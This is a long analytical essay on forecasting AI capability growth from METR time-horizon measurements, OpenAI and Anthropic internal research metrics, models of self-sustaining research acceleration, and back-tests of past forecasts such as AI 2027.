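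Rodriguez reports two replies. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that the scores weren't METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and benchmarks and without certain models, and progress was still about twice as fast in almost every version. But leaving out a model doesn't fully allow for a jump, because if a larger training run permanently raises the level of later models, the line will still be too steep without Mythos.

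Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past models. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may have been less closely tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models. Todd had raised the possibility of catch-up in the spring, since Anthropic had previously trailed on the index. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look fast. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

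A forecast of when any company will automate AI research depends partly on whether the whole frontier has sped up. If Anthropic's index rises 1.9 times as fast as the earlier 15.7 points a year, it gains about 30 points a year. At five points per doubling, Anthropic's time horizons would double every two months. METR's November update, which isn't limited to Anthropic, found a doubling time of 3.6 months. The conversion is crude because the five points refer to Epoch's index rather than Anthropic's, but the difference is large. Starting from Astra's 40 hours, a horizon of one work-year would be 11 months away at the faster rate and 20 months away at METR's. Until released models from several companies show such fast growth, 3.6 months is the safer figure for the industry.

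**More inputs.** Research can also speed up because a company spends more on it. In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson lists several interpretations of METR's result that don't require a feedback loop, including a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning and diminishing returns to money and hardware. If Anthropic had to increase its inputs several times over to double its pace, the doubling would be a sign that progress is getting more expensive. METR's finding that total training compute grew steadily answers only part of this argument, because the company could still have shifted compute towards reinforcement learning, hired more people or bought more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli accepts that progress has sped up but thinks extra computing power for experiments is a likely cause.

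How much AI helps researchers partly limits how much of the acceleration it can explain. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if the new code was as good and concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled the researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

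A doubling of researchers' output doesn't double the pace of progress, because progress also requires computing power. Todd reckoned that 1.6 times the labour productivity would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. If the same relation holds for larger gains, the overall speed-up is the productivity gain raised to the power of 0.39:

| Productivity gain | Basis | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
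| 2 times | Kwa's lower bound | 1.3 |
| 4 times | needed for AI's share of METR's doubling | 1.7 |
| 12 times | staff polls in October | 2.6 |

METR's estimate therefore requires AI to have made Anthropic's researchers about four times as productive. That gain is well within the range of the other evidence, but the exponent is a guess. With the lower weight on labour in Kwa's simulation model, the required gain would be twelvefold, and METR's attribution would be hard to believe unless the staff's answers were accurate.

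### What feedback needs in order to sustain itself

Even if AI caused the acceleration, growth could soon settle at the new rate or slow again. Research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, so acceleration continues only if each round of progress increases research capacity enough to make up for the greater difficulty of the next. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the conditions under which progress keeps accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers.

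In his model, AI progress can increase research capacity by raising either capability or efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Many weak researchers can't replace a strong one in this model, so no number of first-year students would equal the best AI researcher.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold up everything else. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and has unlimited computing power for them. With the value of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses for how easily tasks can substitute for each other, total research capacity is then at most about six times what the humans could achieve alone. At three quarters of all tasks, the limit is about 35 times. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power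 over more and more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Tadepalli calculates a return for each:

efficiency return = *λη*/*β*

capability return = *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*)

When the technology level rises by 1%, efficiency rises by *η*% and the share of human-only tasks shrinks by *μ*%. A higher *β* means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, *λ* is below one when researchers duplicate each other's work, and *σ* is the substitution value of 0.61. Acceleration sustains itself only if both returns are greater than one. In the long run, the smaller return determines how growth changes.

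Tadepalli estimated the capability return from the trend in METR's time horizons and an assumption about how many research tasks there are of each length. He got 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. He estimated the efficiency return mainly from published estimates of algorithmic progress and got 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations.

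The central estimate of the efficiency return, 1.07, is just above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth, but the acceleration would be so gradual that over a few years it would be hard to distinguish from steady growth. In the model's long-run limit, each doubling of cumulative research, adjusted for duplicated work, multiplies the growth rate by 2^(return − 1). At a return of 1.07, the growth rate rises by 5% with each doubling of research, so it takes about 14 doublings for the growth rate to double. At 0.45, the growth rate falls by about a third with each doubling, and at 2.52 it almost triples, provided the capability return isn't lower.

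Tadepalli's model uses computing power only to run AI researchers and leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments could stop an intelligence explosion, so the 49% is not the probability that one will happen in the near future. Whitfill and colleagues treat compute for experiments as the only limit. Combining the two models would probably give a lower chance of self-sustaining acceleration than Tadepalli found, and shorter delays from a compute slowdown than Whitfill and colleagues found.

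METR's doubling doesn't show that either of Tadepalli's conditions holds, because Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout. A better sign would be a growth rate that keeps rising while computing power grows no faster than before. METR saw indications that some growth rates had recently increased further, and it saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months. But it said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation and that it wasn't confident in the result.

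The most useful missing measurement is the rate of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. Among the 20% of Tadepalli's simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, acceleration sustained itself in 85%, compared with none of the slowest 20%. Anthropic gave METR its historical data on algorithmic efficiency, which could narrow the range of estimates for at least one company, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the public report.

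## How the choice of tasks changes the forecast

The growth rates so far were measured on tasks that somebody could collect, time and score, but AI research includes a lot of work that nobody has turned into a test. The task distribution (the mix of tasks behind a measurement) can therefore make a predicted date wrong in two ways. AI's horizon may be shorter on research work than on the test tasks by a constant factor. It may also grow more slowly on research work.

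### Level and growth rate

Suppose the horizon on real research is *k* times shorter than on the test tasks. If both double every *D* months, this delays every crossing date by the same *D* × log₂ *k* months, as an error in the required horizon would. If the real horizon takes longer to double, *D*′ months, the gap between the two keeps growing and itself doubles every

1 / (1/*D* − 1/*D*′) months

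If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months on one set of tasks and every five months on another, the ratio between the two horizons doubles about every 13 months. The table starts from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks and assumes a four-hour horizon on real research.

| Required horizon | METR's tasks, 3.6 months per doubling | Real research, 3.6 months | Real research, 5 months | Real research, 7 months |
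|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work month | 7 months | 19 months | 27 months | 38 months |
| One work year | 20 months | 32 months | 45 months | 63 months |
| Ten work years | 32 months | 44 months | 61 months | 86 months |

If both horizons grow at the same rate, the tenfold gap delays the forecast date by 12 months in every row. If real horizons instead double every seven months, the delay is two and a half years for a horizon of one work month and four and a half years for a horizon of ten work years.

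Testing one model on both kinds of work is enough to measure how much its performance differs between them, but measuring a difference in how fast performance improves requires comparable results for several generations of models, and those are much rarer.

### Messier tasks and other fields

METR has never claimed that its tasks are typical of real work. Kwa and colleagues listed five systematic differences: a program scores every task, the AI system doesn't have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake is rarely fatal, and the environment seldom changes unless the system changes it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks these differences make the headline result nearly meaningless. He notes that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the half of the tasks rated messier, and argues that METR should have made this the main result because those tasks are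 closer to real work.

This objection concerns the level of the trend. The models in that comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and Kwa and colleagues found that success on the messier tasks was rising at a similar pace to success on the less messy ones. If that also holds for research work, METR's chart gives dates that are too early by a fixed number of months. But the comparison covers only mild messiness, because even the messier tasks had to be ones a program could score.

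In July 2025 METR extended the method to nine other benchmarks and found similar exponential trends in other fields but different absolute horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude is 3.3 doublings, which take a year at the recent rate, so a field whose horizon is a thousand times shorter than software's would be three years behind.

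That calculation works only if the growth rates are very similar. AI needs 12 doublings to get from a thousandth of 40 hours (2.4 minutes) to a work month, so each extra month of doubling time delays the date by a year.

Even a modest change of tasks can affect the estimated growth rate. When METR switched to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it kept most of the old tasks, but its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

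In a forecast that starts from Opus 4.5 and uses the trend since 2023, the new tasks bring forward the date when AI reaches a work-month horizon by about six and a half months. The 11% rise in Opus 4.5's own horizon accounts for only three or four weeks of this, and the shorter doubling time accounts for the rest. METR chose the additional tasks without rigid selection criteria. The confidence intervals didn't rule out a change of this size, but they are meant to cover the variation from using an entirely new set of tasks, and the old and updated sets overlap heavily.

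The way people score a task also affects the forecast. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a study in which METR researchers asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected solutions were badly written, some damaged existing code, and a fair number didn't fix the problem. The maintainers re-approved only 68% of the human solutions that the projects had adopted, and the researchers corrected for this strictness.

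Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes according to the automatic tests and about eight minutes according to the maintainers. The difference is 2.6 doublings, or nine to ten months of progress at the recent rate. The success rate also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly by the maintainers' standard. The researchers consider this slower rise statistically weaker evidence, and five models are too few to establish whether the gap is growing.

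### Who supplied the human times

Witkin objects even more strongly to the human completion times used to calculate the horizons. For HCAST, its largest set of tasks, METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its employees' professional network. For the 97 HCAST tasks in the original collection, METR had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Witkin argues that a few people from one social circle can't represent software engineers in general.

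METR compares AI with competent newcomers to a project, not with the average engineer, which partly answers Witkin's critique. If the acquaintances METR timed are unusually good, their times are too short and AI's time horizons are longer than METR reports. The predicted dates would then be too late, whereas Witkin's critique suggests they are too early.

Witkin's point about pay supports the opposite conclusion. METR paid the engineers $50 to $100 an hour, so working slowly earned them more. Engineers who succeeded also got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time for the task, and whoever solved it fastest got another bonus of the full rate times that average.

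An engineer paid $100 an hour for a task that takes four hours on average would earn $800 by finishing first in two hours, or by taking six hours and not finishing first. Anyone who might finish first, or who has other work to do, therefore has a good reason to hurry. An engineer with no chance of finishing first gains $100 for each extra hour, so Witkin is right that the incentive was imperfect. But even if everyone took twice as long as necessary, correcting the time horizons would delay the predicted dates by only one doubling time.

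The possibility that models have memorised answers is harder to dismiss. METR acknowledges that about 34% of the HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the original collection and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public task descriptions. If all models benefited equally, memorisation would raise the measured time horizons without changing their growth rate. If newer models have memorised more, some of the measured growth is memorisation, and the public horizons are not enough to work out how much.

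### Tasks that require judgement

In its November 2026 update, METR had models design evaluations, none of which its staff found useful. It also tested the models' judgement by having them score philosophical arguments. The models did worse than humans at this, according to Newsroom America. The scoring task probably resembles the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, a collection of rated arguments that METR (2026) used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

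Models show signs of progress on evaluation design. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR now rates models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful. METR may have set the bar lower than usefulness, or the finding may also cover weaker models. Either way, a doubling time can't be calculated from two verbal grades. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

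*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more realistic test by a team at Princeton. The team asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave AI agents these questions, thousands of dollars of credit and six days. The researchers reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped these directions on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats rather than changing course.

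The test is a weak measure of the average failure rate, because it covered only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But it suggests that the agents weren't short of time or money. A person who works for six days uses the first days to decide what to do with the rest, and tasks with fixed goals hardly test the ability to make that decision.

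Research can be difficult even when a program scores the result. Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, have cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR used the competition to measure an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, humans needed roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% speed-up, though METR considers this figure very uncertain.

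Six AI models started from the record of March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that survived checking, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work. The newer models were clearly better, but a doubling time can't be calculated from a starting value of zero, so a forecaster would need at least one more generation of models before extending this series.

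### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies can observe how well their systems do on real research work. In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a human. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. A task could count as a success even if people had intervened, as they had at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

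The November report has a longer series and, according to Naam, an updated method, so the two sets of figures aren't interchangeable. OpenAI estimates that the success rate of agents working on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Agents' success varied more with the kind of task than with its length. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that they answered 72% of technical questions successfully but succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluation. The lowest rate was 25%, for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete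 nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

A logistic curve of the kind METR uses converts these percentages into horizons. With only two groups of tasks, the curve is a straight line through two points on the log-odds scale. The points are at task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the groups' ranges.

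| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data thus show fast growth at 50% success and slow growth at 80%, because agents improved more, in log-odds, on longer tasks than on shorter ones. This flattened the curve of success rate against task length, which widened the gap between its 50% and 80% points.

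If the slope had stayed the same, both horizons would have doubled at the same rate. The doubling time would have been between 2.5 and 4.6 months, depending on which month's slope and which group of tasks one uses. METR's figure of 3.6 months is within that range.

The 80% result is extremely sensitive to small changes in the rates, because it comes from extending the line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. If the October rates had been 47% and 34% instead of 46% and 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 25 minutes and its doubling time 7 months instead of 19. The doubling time of the 50% horizon would have fallen only from 5 months to 4.6.

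In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Extending October's line to 24 hours of work gives a success rate of about 17%. OpenAI's claim can still be true, because the definition includes human direction and sets no success rate, but a forecaster can't treat it as evidence of a 50% horizon of several days.

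OpenAI's surveys come closer to the definition of the automated coder, the milestone at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI for coding. Researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 respondents preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help plus a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The agents are evidently very valuable to the team, but most researchers in the first survey would not give up the majority of their colleagues for them.

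### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam uses such data to argue that the popular charts are wrong about both the level and the growth of AI's abilities. By his calculation, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to this level to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The Google figure comes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. That chart covers a single period, so it can't be used to measure growth.

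Todd's ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google imply benchmark horizons of about nine and six hours at 80% success. He derived these horizons from scores on Epoch's index; METR didn't measure them. The same method overestimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon by 50% when he used Anthropic's version of the index. Correcting an error of that size would reduce the OpenAI ratio from 33 to 22.

A difference in units may explain much of the rest. METR measures tasks by how long they take newcomers, and newcomers to METR's own code needed 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's researchers would need, the same ratio would reduce the unexplained gap from a factor of 33 to a factor of two to seven. The gap then wouldn't be evidence that AI is 33 times worse at real work than at tests. A forecaster who states the required horizon in insiders'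 hours still has to correct for the full gap, which takes five doublings, or 18 months at the recent rate.

Measuring horizons at 80% success rather than 50% also enlarges the gap. At 50%, Astra's 40 hours on METR's tasks are about 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated above for OpenAI. Real requests include some that nobody could fulfil as written, whereas METR removes broken tasks. If 10% of requests are impossible, an 80% success rate overall requires 89% on the others. On a curve as flat as October's, that alone makes the 80% horizon almost three times shorter. If more than 20% are impossible, no system can have an 80% horizon on this work, however capable it is. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but it depends on an estimate of how many requests are impossible.

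Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 3.8-fold between March and October. On the calculation above, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold, so the gap roughly tripled. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, which widened the gap by about half. If the slope of the curve didn't really change, growth was between 2.9-fold and 7-fold, and the gap may have narrowed.

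So the data support Naam's claim that there is a large gap, and give some support to his view that reliability is lagging behind. They can't show how fast the gap is growing. His own comparison at 80% covers an even shorter period, from June to October.

How much this matters for a forecast is clear from the dates for a work-month horizon on OpenAI's own tasks.

| Success rate | October 2026 horizon | Doubling time | One work month (167 hours) |
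|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 hours | 3.6 months, as on METR's tasks | August 2028 |
| 50% | 2.2 hours | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 3.6 months, as on METR's tasks | July 2029 |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

A one-point change in two percentages would bring the last date forward by about nine years, so it isn't a serious forecast. But it explains how Naam and the forecasters he criticises can look at the same companies and disagree by a decade. If AI research will be automated once AI can be trusted with most tasks unsupervised, the 80% horizon matters most, though current data measure it worst. If researchers can easily check the results and try again, the 50% horizon is more relevant.

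### Which tasks researchers delegate

OpenAI's success rate for tasks of two to four hours rose by 23 points, but OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to the agents. Suppose that agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks for running models, and that researchers delegate equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring rises to 70% of the delegated tasks, the overall rate rises to 63%, even though the agents are no better at either kind of task. A shift like this could explain almost half of the 23-point gain.

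There is some evidence for such a shift. OpenAI's September report found that agent use grew notably between January and August in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. However, OpenAI measured use by the amount of text the agents produced, not the number of tasks, and the increases may have been mostly in tasks shorter than two hours.

Delegation can also hide progress, because researchers trust better agents with vaguer and more difficult requests. OpenAI reports that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level tasks. A four-hour task in October may then be harder for AI than a four-hour task in March, in which case the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents improve. The published figures don't show which effect is larger. OpenAI could clarify this by running successive models on a fixed sample of past requests, or by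 publishing success rates for each kind of work over time.

Anthropic avoids part of this problem by counting all of its research instead of only the tasks that people delegate. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a change in their ratings could look like a change in the work. The share can also rise because Anthropic does more of the kind of work that Claude can lead.

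Todd has extended this series to 2027, but many different curves fit two data points. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 90% in late 2027, while a logistic curve through the same points reaches it around the end of January 2027. Neither curve accounts for how hard the last tenth of the work is. If that tenth is choosing what to study, people could remain the bottleneck long after Claude leads most of the rest.

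## How earlier extrapolations fared

The forecast dates given so far are all in the future, but some older projections can now be checked against what happened. Only a projection published before the outcome is a real test of extrapolation, because someone who fits a curve afterwards can choose one that matches.

### A back-test of the seven-month trend

A back-test applies a forecasting rule to a past date and compares the result with what happened next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 and had a horizon of 60 minutes, according to METR (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. With the 207-day doubling time of Kwa and colleagues, its expected horizon is

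60 minutes × 2^(346/207) = 3.2 hours

METR measured about 12 hours, almost four times as much. The table adds two faster rates and a later model, GPT-6 Astra. All the predictions start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Doubling time | Published | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days (models since 2019) | 2025 | 3.2 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 118 days (models since 2024) | 2025 | 7.6 hours | 26 hours |
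| 89 days (models since 2024, new tasks) | January 2026 | 15 hours | 76 hours |
| METR's measurement | | about 12 hours | about 40 hours |

The 207-day trend's prediction is 1.9 doublings too low for Opus 4.6 and 2.6 too low for Astra. Measurement noise doesn't explain the miss for Opus 4.6, because even the lower end of METR's interval is above five hours. A forecaster who trusted the 207-day trend in February 2025 would have expected a 12-hour horizon in March 2027, 13 months after a model reached it.

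The 89-day rate predicts Opus 4.6 much better, but it wasn't available in February 2025. METR calculated it from models released up to November 2025, so its data already cover 273 of the 346 days, all but the 73 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the 89-day rate predicts 9.4 hours for Opus 4.6 and the 207-day rate predicts 6.8. Both are well inside METR's wide interval, so the Opus 4.6 result doesn't show which rate is more accurate.

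The 118-day rate is the fairest test of what a careful reader could have predicted, because Kwa and colleagues had already pointed out in 2025 that recent growth looked faster than the long-run trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites 118 days as their estimate of the doubling time since 2024. Predictions based on that rate are only 0.6 or 0.7 doublings too low for both models. In early 2025, though, only a handful of models supported it, and the long-run trend looked like the safer choice.

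Part of the seven-month trend's miss could come from METR's change of tasks in January 2026, since the trend's rate was measured on the old tasks and the 12 hours on the new ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven systems that have horizons on both. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new horizons against the old was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. Adjusting the 207-day rate for this raises the prediction for Opus 4.6 from 3.2 to 4 hours, or to 5 hours at the top of the interval. The change of tasks therefore accounts for at most about a third of the miss. The comparison with Astra is rougher, because METR measured that model on a third set of tasks.

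Epoch's capability index did better in a similar retrospective test. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Their projection for October 2028, which can't be checked yet, extends a trend of 0.55 units a year and converts the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. That trend is slower than the 0.689 units a year they found after April 2024. If they meant 40-hour work weeks and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI will reach 17 weeks around the end of November 2027, almost a year earlier than projected.

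### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress before anyone measured time horizons. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt organised a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13% in June 2022, but it was 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, they expected 57% and the best model scored 67.5%. They were too optimistic about one benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could correctly label deliberately altered pictures.

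On 14 January 2026, before she joined METR, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by the end of the year, and explained how she arrived at her forecast. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little because growth might have sped up. In the footnotes to her post, Cotra works out what other rates would have given from the same five hours:

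| Growth rate | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 212 days per doubling (2019 to 2025, first version of METR's paper) | 16 hours |
| Two doublings a year | 20 hours |
| 118 days per doubling (since 2024) | 43 hours |
| 3.5 months per doubling (2025 only) | 54 hours |

She also noticed that she had counted from the start of January, although Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November. The extra month would have raised every figure in the table.

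Within weeks, Opus 4.6 made Cotra's forecast look too low. METR's collection contained 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts, and four every time. On 5 March Cotra wrote that she now expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's, if METR could still measure it. A doubling time of 3.5 months, starting from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, gives almost exactly that.

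The latest measurement, the 40-hour horizon that Faisal reports for Astra, lies between her two forecasts. It is well above the median of her January forecast and equal to its 80th percentile. A calibrated forecaster should expect a result at or above the 80th percentile one time in five, so this miss alone isn't strong evidence of bad judgement. Her March forecast implied about 47 hours for a model released when Astra was, which is close to the reported figure. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from Astra's level, it will reach 85 hours at the end of December, a little short of the 100 hours she forecast.

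The official result may stay at 40 hours even if a better model exists by then. METR warns readers not to treat its horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. It did not publish its figure for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, until 4 February 2026, and its tracker lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 without horizons. A forecast of the longest *reported* horizon therefore depends partly on how quickly METR measures new models.

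In January Cotra also predicted that the best score on Epoch's index would rise from 154 to 169 points by the end of 2026. Epoch's trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, so the forecast looks accurate so far. But it implied a longer time horizon than she gave. If the horizon doubles with every five points, a 15-point rise means three doublings, from five hours to 40. The conversion comes from 80% horizons, but it suggests she could have caught the error in January by comparing her two forecasts.

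A panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 made a similar mistake. Their median forecast for the best 80% horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours. The best measured value was already 3.1 hours on 8 May, so the forecast allowed for only a 10% increase over almost eight months. If 80% horizons doubled every 3.6 months from then on, the best would reach about 14 hours by the end of December.

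The experts' forecast was more reasonable than it looks, because anyone who answered before May could have reached the median by continuing the long-run trend. METR's first estimate of Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, in February, was 63 minutes. Going from there to 3.4 hours by the end of December takes 1.7 doublings of 6.4 months each, close to the long-run doubling time of seven months.

### Forecasts that were too high

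The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, overestimated how fast AI would progress that year. Its authors graded it and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the pace they predicted. A later grading raised this to about 75%. If progress from the start of 2025 continued at 65% of the predicted pace, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen in August 2029. At 75%, they would happen at the end of 2028.

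Readers noticed the shortfall as early as August 2025, when *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported GPT-5's results on LessWrong and others compared them with the *AI 2027* scenario. One pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had been about 64% when *AI 2027* came out and should have reached 85% by the end of August. It was 75%, a gain of 11 points instead of 21, or roughly half the predicted pace. This is a crude measure, because points near the top of a benchmark are harder to gain, but it fits the official grades.

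Another reader compared GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes with the scenario's superexponential curve, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. The reader doubted that anyone would release a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon that year, and nobody did. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about three doublings below the curve.

Yet Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of three to four hours in spring 2026. The curve was three doublings too high at the end of 2025, but AI came close to the predicted level only a few months late. On a steep curve, a short delay can look like a large error in hours, so grading a forecast on pace is more informative than comparing horizons on a particular day.

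The same effect explains part of Naam's criticism. According to Naam, the scenario's fast-takeoff version had AI completing tasks that take several months by late 2026, at 80% success on a METR-style scale. Todd's conversion from index scores gives about nine hours, which is more than four doublings below even one work month, although the scenario's pace was only moderately too fast. Naam's figure of more than a hundredfold compares the scenario with real work inside AI companies, so it combines this error with the gap between benchmarks and real tasks. He acknowledges that *AI 2027* had warned of such a gap.

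*AI 2027* scored worst on the uplift that people get from AI. One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's grading was surprised by the low score, because he had seen more progress than he expected towards the end of 2025 and thought that uplift should rise with coding horizons. He suspected that the score was low partly because the data were poor and partly because *AI 2027* had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start. By November 2026, Zvi considered METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Within a year, the scenario's predictions about research had gone from being judged far too fast to being judged somewhat too slow. Either AI's contribution rose very abruptly, or the measurements are too rough to support either judgment.

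Some people had expected even more progress in 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments that companies would scale up reinforcement learning enormously and reach an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of that. He concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours, by METR's best estimate, less than six months after GPT-5.

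### What the errors have in common

Most of the forecasts that were too low used the long-run growth rate after growth had sped up. Cotra thinks she would have done better to use the previous year's growth instead of the previous seven years'. The last two years support her. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically, which would mean a 3.9-fold or 3.3-fold increase over a year. By Cotra's calculation, it doubled every 3.5 months in 2025, an increase of nearly elevenfold. Both rates were therefore much too slow, but the 2024 rate was slightly closer. For 2026, the 2025 doubling time of 3.5 months is almost identical to METR's latest estimate of 3.6.

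Two years of data are thin evidence for the rule of extrapolating from the previous year's growth rate. Cotra proposed it after seeing which window would have worked, and growth sped up or held steady in both years. If growth slows, the previous year's rate will be too fast and the long-run trend will again give better forecasts.

Cotra and the expert panel both underestimated time horizons in 2026 because of the same acceleration, so their low forecasts are not independent of each other. If horizons had gone back to doubling every seven months after Opus 4.5, METR would have measured about 14 hours for Astra. Cotra's median would then look slightly high, and forecasters would probably be warning against extrapolating short bursts of growth. Cotra has also forecast too high before. By her own account, her predictions for 2025 were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, though far too low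 on AI companies' revenue.

*AI 2027* erred for a different reason. It predicted that growth would accelerate continuously, based partly on the belief that AI was already giving researchers substantial help. At least some of the predicted acceleration did occur, but later than in the scenario. Forecasters can therefore be right about whether a trend will speed up or slow down but wrong about when, and the timing error is what matters to someone planning ahead.

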